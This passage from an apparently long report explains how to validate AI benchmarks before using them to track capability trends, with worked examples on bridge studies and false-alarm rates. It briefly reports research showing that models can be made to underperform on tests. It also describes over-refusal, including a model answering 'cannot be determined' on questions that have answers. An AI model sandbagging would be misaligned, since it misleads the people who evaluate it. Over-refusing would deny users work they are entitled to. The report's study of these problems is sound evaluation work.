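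The laboratory trial's small size explains the lack of a significant result better than it explains the low completion rates. A real 1.4-fold benefit would usually go undetected in a trial this small, and such a benefit might produce the model group's consistent lead across the 22 steps. But experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The observed rate was 5.2%, with a 95% interval reaching only about 13%, so their forecast was too high. They had expected 12% of the internet group to succeed, which implies a ratio of 2.25 between the two groups, and the trial does not rule out a ratio that large.

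The evidence on whether newer models would do better is mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and cope better with poorly written questions. This supports the prediction about computer work, but it comes from checking advice, not from new laboratory work.

Other tests suggest that choosing what to do remains difficult. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a decision and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had much of the knowledge they had failed to use. The company that built the test, which is looking for partners, ran each agent only once per task, so small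 differences in the scores mean little. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because benchmarks built from figures selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

### What the null result can and cannot reassure about

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could help a novice less than their scores on question sets suggested. A model that beat 94% of virologists on a written test did not give beginners a virologist's skill. METR says the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

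The trial does not show that VCT scores are useless or that the danger is small. It tested one route to harm, in which a novice learns basic laboratory work. People with training might gain more, since they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. Real users could also have more than eight weeks, or use software that others have built around a model. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one working process, all of which would make a real attempt harder.

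The null result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. If completing the work requires many correct decisions, as in Anthropic's protocol trial, better advice could have little visible effect for several generations of models and then a large one. The higher VCT scores are a reason to repeat the trial, but they can't be used to predict its result.

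One trial provides only one data point on how test scores relate to laboratory benefit, which is not enough to estimate how much risk rises when scores rise. If the next trial found that novices with newer models succeeded three times as often as those without, VCT scores would have risen along with the benefit, but so would scores on nearly every other benchmark. Two trials could not show which benchmark best predicts the benefit. Comparing several models in the same trial would help more. METR notes that adding a model is fairly simple once participants have been recruited. It also notes that the whole trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for VCT.

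Even a reliable measure of laboratory benefit would not measure risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with double the chance of a human-caused outbreak. That conversion is a judgement, but it takes into account that most people who could do the work would never try to cause harm, and that those who did try would face other obstacles.

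## How to validate a benchmark before using it to track change

The Virology Capabilities Test at least has a laboratory trial to compare with its scores, which most benchmarks lack. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and about half (53.4%) gave any evidence that it measured the intended property. Most (78.2%) defined that property, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Of the benchmarks, 42.6% used data from existing ones.

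Only 16.0% of the reviewed articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and this finding weakens claims about trends the most. Without an error estimate, nobody can tell whether a new model's three-point gain is progress or chance. These percentages are approximate, because the experts agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them reviewed. The review also excludes tests that companies publish without peer review, which matter a great deal in safety decisions.

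Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks made specifically for safety.

| Feature | Share of safety benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fixed, predefined data | 89% |
| Tests only for risks already known | 81% |
| Pass/fail rates as the main or only measure | 79% |
| Isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer | 68% |
| Documented blind spots | 34% |

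A pass rate gives trivial and catastrophic failures equal weight, so it can improve while the worst failures become more common. Fixed questions are an advantage for tracking a trend, as long as models have not trained on them. Yu and colleagues, however, count fixed data as another weakness, because few benchmarks document the sources of randomness in their scores.

Neither team examined whether a benchmark can support a claim about change, which takes more than a valid score on a single date. The following procedure combines their recommendations with lessons from the earlier cases:

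1. Write down the trend claim and the decision it will inform.
2. List what the benchmark's original purpose allowed its makers to leave out.
3. Check that the test does not just measure general capability under another name.
4. Obtain criterion evidence.
5. Freeze a reference set of questions and models.
6. Run a bridge study at every change of questions, harness, grader or budget.
7. Publish the link error.
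8. Refit the trend at past dates and count the false alarms.
9. Fix the breakpoint and the decision rule in advance.
10. Name the conditions for retiring the test.

The first three steps are cheap, and any of them can show that the benchmark is unsuitable before anyone pays for the rest.

### Stating the claim

Suppose a government agency gives its departments 30 days to install security updates. It is considering cutting this to 14 because AI models are getting better at turning published software flaws into working attacks. The claim that "AI hacking is accelerating" is too vague to test, but the agency could test whether the best public model's score on a specific set of 200 flaws, at no more than $50 per attempt, has risen at least twice as fast over the past year as over the two years before.

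Salaudeen and colleagues recommend deciding early whether a claim is about something directly measurable, such as success on a stated set of tasks, or an abstract property, such as reasoning. The agency only needs to know about attacks on published flaws, so it can avoid a claim about general hacking ability, which would need much more evidence.

The agency then compares its own use of the test with the original one. If the makers of the flaw set wanted to rank models, they had no reason to include defenders, record the cost of each attempt or add flaws easy enough for a model from three years ago. All three omissions matter to the agency. Ranking models also involves assuming that every developer wants a high score, but a developer facing a safety rule might prefer a low one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a review of about 110 critical studies, cites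 research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests. It also cites a finding that more than 70% of the datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains, so mismatches of purpose are probably not rare.

### General capability under another name

Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability, as mentioned in the first section. This creates a risk that ordinary capability gains will be presented as progress on safety, which researchers call safetywashing.

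*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* extends this work to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Seventeen of the benchmarks have capability labels, such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 have safety labels, such as bias, privacy or refusal. The researchers ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed. If the labels describe what the benchmarks measure, two bias benchmarks should agree better with each other than either does with a reasoning benchmark. Four benchmarks were too saturated to use and four gave unreliable scores because of their answer formats, which left 48.

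Many of the safety labels failed this check. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Capability labels did little better, since reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were hard to tell apart. Refusal tests, however, measured something distinct. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and OR-Bench, a benchmark for this over-refusal, matched its own label far better than any capability label tested.

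The researchers checked individual benchmarks with a relabelling test. They took the average strength of a benchmark's correlations with benchmarks under a proposed label and subtracted the average for those under its current label. For accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, the difference was 0.15 in favour of reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

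BBQ accuracy can therefore rise because models reason better, with no change in bias, and it can also fall without any increase in bias. According to the forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, accuracy on the BBQ questions that do have an answer dropped from 88% to 81% to 72% over recent Claude models, while Opus 4.8's measured bias stayed close to zero. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, it had almost always replied that the answer could not be determined. Someone tracking only accuracy might have mistaken this growing caution for an increase in prejudice.

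In a joint analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Benchmarks graded by a language model formed a separate group. Replacing a multiple-choice test with a model-graded one may therefore change what the trend measures, even if both tests have the same label.

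These correlations may partly reflect general ability, because large models do better than small ones on nearly everything. The study does not control for this, but suggests that future work should. Separate analyses of models from before and after October 2024 gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on mixing old and new models.

The agency can run its flaw set on a few dozen models with known general scores and check how well those scores predict each model's flaw score. If they predict it almost perfectly, a rise on the flaw set is not separate evidence about attacks. The danger may still be growing, since general capability could itself make attacks easier, but the agency should describe the trend as one in general capability. A general index would also be cheaper to maintain.

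### Evidence from outside the test

The agency could get criterion evidence by having professional security testers use different models to attack a copy of a department's network. It could also use records of how soon real attacks follow the publication of a flaw. The records cost less but are harder to interpret, because that delay also depends on how many attackers there are and what other tools they use. The experiment with testers isolates the model's contribution.

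As with a repeat of the biology trial, comparing one old model with one new one would not show which benchmark predicts the benefit. A better design compares pairs of models with the same general score but different flaw scores. If testers consistently get further with the model that has the higher flaw score, the flaw set provides information that the general score does not.

Even a score that predicts behaviour accurately does not measure risk on its own, because risk also depends on how often the relevant situation occurs. Yu and colleagues recommend combining a model's failure rate with an estimate of that frequency, and show that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in the resulting risk. Suppose a model complies with 2% of requests for help with an attack. It gives 20 harmful answers per million requests on a service where one request in 1,000 is of this kind, and two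 per million on a service where one in 10,000 is. If the next model complies with only 1%, but such requests triple on the first service, harmful answers there rise to 30 per million despite the better benchmark score.

### Freezing questions and models

The reference set should contain questions at every level of difficulty, so that early models score above zero and later ones do not immediately reach the maximum score. The agency also needs reference models that it can retest whenever something changes. Models with downloadable weights are the safest choice, because no company can withdraw a copy that the agency has stored.

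Freezing means recording more than a model's name. Yu and colleagues list the access point and date, a checksum that identifies the exact weights, any compression of the model, the settings used to generate answers, and the random seeds. They also recommend keeping the exact wording of prompts and scoring rubrics, and the version of any model used as a judge.

The model that judges a benchmark can become unavailable as easily as the models being tested. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports results on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks based on questions from real users. The original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available, so Anthropic used its own Opus 4.6. The benchmark's developers had found that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. Such a shift doesn't affect a ranking, but it would hide most of the gains that a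 trend is supposed to show.

### Rescoring old models after a change

The same system card contains a good example of how to change a grader. On two tests about scientific figures and charts, a model grades the answers. The grader used to be given the tested model's reasoning as well as its answer. Anthropic removed the reasoning and re-evaluated all the earlier models with the new grader. The change had a negligible effect, which readers could only have guessed without the re-evaluation.

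Changes to the test setup noticeably affected scores on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Anthropic fixed a fault in the zoom tool and raised the limit for each turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then retested earlier models and found that it had underreported their performance. With the new setup, Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% and Opus 4.7 scored 82.8%. If Anthropic had applied the changes only to Opus 4.8, part of the increase due to the new setup would have looked like an improvement in the model.

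New questions can make an improvement look like a decline. On version 2 of Finance Agent, a test of research into company filings, Opus 4.8 scored 53.9% and Opus 4.7 scored 51.5%, a gain of 2.4 points. But Opus 4.7 scored 63.4% on version 1.1, which is much easier, so comparing that score with Opus 4.8's score on version 2 would show a false drop of 9.5 points. Testing one model on both versions is enough to reveal this mistake, but not to estimate how much other models' scores would shift.

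A fault can also affect only some models. On a biosecurity test with ten parts, Opus 4.8 succeeded on seven and the generally stronger Mythos Preview on none. Anthropic believes the zero is mainly due to a grading script that penalised Mythos Preview for a reasonable approach. Rescoring Opus 4.8 alone would not have revealed the fault, which is one reason to run several different models on both versions.

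### A bridge study with five models

Suppose the agency changes its harness to give models better debugging tools but keeps the same questions. Model P scored 58% with the old harness, and its developer has since withdrawn it. Model Q came out six months after P and scores 67% with the new harness. The old trend was 8 points a year. A gain of 9 points in six months is 18 points a year, so the slope ratio is 2.25, which would meet the agency's condition for shortening the deadline.

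Five other models are still available, and the agency runs them with both harnesses.

| Model | Old harness | New harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 39% | +4 |
| B | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| C | 52% | 54% | +2 |
| D | 60% | 69% | +9 |
| E | 66% | 69% | +3 |

The average difference is 5 points, so P would probably have scored about 63% with the new harness. With that correction, Q's gain shrinks from 9 points to 4, or 8 points a year. This matches the old trend, so the slope ratio falls to 1.

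The agency then estimates the uncertainty in this correction. The five differences have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and dividing by the square root of five gives a link error of 1.3 points for the average shift. Each score also has a sampling error, which the agency has measured at 1 point by repeating its runs. The choice of questions adds no further error because both versions use the same ones.

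Sampling error alone would give the differences a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points. The observed 2.9 is twice that, so the new harness evidently helps some models more than others. P might have gained 2 points, like C, or 9, like D. Allowing for this variation, the error of Q's gain over P is 2.9 × √(1 + 1/5), or 3.2 points. This figure already includes the sampling errors, because they contribute to the spread of the five differences.

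| Treatment of the change | Q's gain over P | Error | Gain needed to stand out (twice the error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Subtract the average shift and add its link error | 4 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Also allow for different effects on different models | 4 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The apparent gain was more than three times the first threshold, but after the full correction it is well within the noise. Doubling the error also sets the threshold too low when there are only five models. The proper multiplier is about 2.8, which raises the last threshold to nearly 9 points.

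Increasing the number of bridge models to 20 would reduce the error only from 3.2 to 3.0, because a more precise estimate of the average shift would still leave P's own response to the new harness unknown. Running P with the new harness would reduce the error to 1.4, and a gain of 4 points would then be clear. In a trend with many old models, their individual responses largely average out, but the link error for the average shift remains because the analyst applies the same correction to all of them. Publishing the link error, as PISA does, lets readers repeat the calculation.

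The agency should also check whether the differences grow with ability or release date, which they do not here. If newer models had gained more from the debugging tools, a single correction of 5 points would be too large for the old models, and the corrected trend would understate recent progress. A correction in percentage points also doesn't work near 0% or 100%, where scores have little room to move. In that case, the agency would need to correct scores on an ability scale, such as the one item response theory provides.

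### False alarms and a rule fixed in advance

The agency can test its alarm rule on past data before relying on it. For each earlier release date, it refits the trend using only the scores it had at the time and records whether the rule would have raised an alarm. It has to use the original scores, even those it has since corrected, or the rule will look more reliable than it would have been. Anthropic did refits of this kind but did not publish the number of false alarms.

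Suppose the agency tests the rule on 12 past dates and it raises three alarms, even though progress stayed on trend after each one. The false alarm rate is 25%, but with only 12 dates the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 57%. The true uncertainty is even larger because refits at neighbouring dates share most of their data. The agency can supplement this short history with simulated histories, as Ho and colleagues did for their capability scale.

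Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data produces extra false alarms. If three possible breakpoints each have an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, and the analyst reports the most striking one, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 27%. The agency avoids this by always comparing the latest 12 months with the 24 before them. Its rule should also state the minimum number of models in each period, how long an acceleration must last, and what happens when the result is unclear.

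Anthropic followed a rule of this kind in one of its biology tests, in which models learn from a small set of measurements of how well RNA sequences work, then predict results for new sequences and design better ones. Two new measures separated recent models better than the old ones did, but they also ranked the models differently. Opus 4.8 had the best prediction score on the old measure but did relatively badly on the new measure of how well models rank the most promising sequences. Anthropic reported both sets of results and still applied its thresholds to the old measures, for consistency with earlier system cards and with the way it had tested people.

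Anthropic has reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the new wording raises the bar, so a model that falls short of it might still meet the old one. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and says its earlier arguments would hold under either wording. A bridge study could help settle such a dispute by having two groups of experts judge the same models, one group using the old wording and the other the new.

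### Retiring a test

Companies and researchers tend to drop a benchmark when its scores become inconvenient or uninteresting. The agency should state its conditions earlier, while it still doesn't know whom they will favour. For the flaw set, it might retire the test when any of these occurs:

- the best models' scores differ by less than their margins of error on two successive occasions;
- reviewers find serious faults in more than 5% of a random sample of questions;
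- models do clearly better on published questions than on equally hard secret ones;
- scores no longer predict how much a model helps professional testers.

The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* gives a simple definition of saturation: a normalised gap of less than 0.05 between the best model and the median one.

A replacement benchmark should start before the old one ends. When CharXiv Reasoning, a figure and chart test, approached saturation, Anthropic added two harder chart tests and ran Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on all three. These overlapping results allow a link between the old and new series, but two closely related models are a weak basis for it. NAEP includes new questions in two consecutive rounds before using them to measure trends. The same rule would suit AI benchmarks if each round included models from several developers.

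### Cost, leaks and withdrawn models

Computing is often the smaller part of the cost of validating a benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* used about 1,050 hours on H200 processors, or a little over $3,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, plus staff time and fees for closed models. Its benchmarks were cheap to run because it left out tasks that take more than one exchange. Agent tests cost more. At the $10 or so that AISI paid for a long cyber attempt, running five models on 70 tasks with two harnesses, five times each, would cost $35,000. A university group might not be able to afford that, but it is a modest sum for a government or an AI company that plans to base policy on the result.

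Criterion evidence from people is far more expensive, as the $1.9 million biology trial shows. Some trend claims don't need it, such as a developer's comparison of its own coding models, but a government needs it before relaxing a safeguard because of reassuring scores. Organisations could share the expense by maintaining one reference set together. The data from the 56-benchmark study are public, so the makers of a new test can run it on some of the same models and repeat the analysis at relatively low cost.

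Leaks are a harder problem, because every test of a closed model sends the questions to its developer's computers. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions back, but those also stop being secret once the agency uses them. The agency could split them into batches and use one at each bridge study, or use them only on models that it runs on its own machines. It could also check for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models' scores dropped significantly. This suggested that the original questions had leaked, although the new ones may also have been harder, as with ExploitBench.

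Once a developer withdraws a model, outside groups may be unable to retest it, even if they have the money. Anthropic could retest its earlier models because it owns them, but an outside group relies on the developer to keep them available. Saving every answer helps when the grader changes, because the new grader can rescore old answers without the model. It doesn't help when the harness or the budget changes, because the model might have acted differently under the new conditions. Governments that use benchmark trends in regulation could require developers to preserve old versions for testing.

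### Decisions that cannot wait

The agency may not have time for the full procedure, since the attacks it fears may come before a trial with professional testers. Weak evidence can still be useful if the agency says how weak it is. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that, for evaluations in general, a test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one.

Even an unreliable alarm can justify a precaution. Suppose the shorter deadline does 1 unit of harm by disrupting work, while keeping the long deadline during a real acceleration does 6 units of harm through attacks that the short one would have prevented. The agency should then shorten the deadline if it thinks the chance of an acceleration is above one in six, or 17%. If it starts at 10%, it keeps the 30-day deadline. An alarm from a method with Ho and colleagues' 38% false alarm rate, and no missed accelerations,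 raises the chance to 23%. The agency should now shorten the deadline, even though the alarm is probably false, because the chance is above 17%.

Organisations may cite weak evidence when it suits them and dismiss it when it doesn't. Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security, and a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to encourage one. Publishing the gaps in validation makes this harder. Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers publish a completed checklist with their work and explain each item they skipped. An agency or company making a trend claim could do the same for the ten steps.

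In the example of P and Q, an honest report would give Q's gain as 4 points after the correction for the new harness, with a margin of error of about 6 points on the generous calculation. That result is consistent with no progress, but also with a gain of 10 points in six months, which is two and a half times the old pace, so it doesn't rule out acceleration. The agency could reasonably shorten the deadline for three months, state when the change will lapse, and use the time to ask P's developer for one more run.
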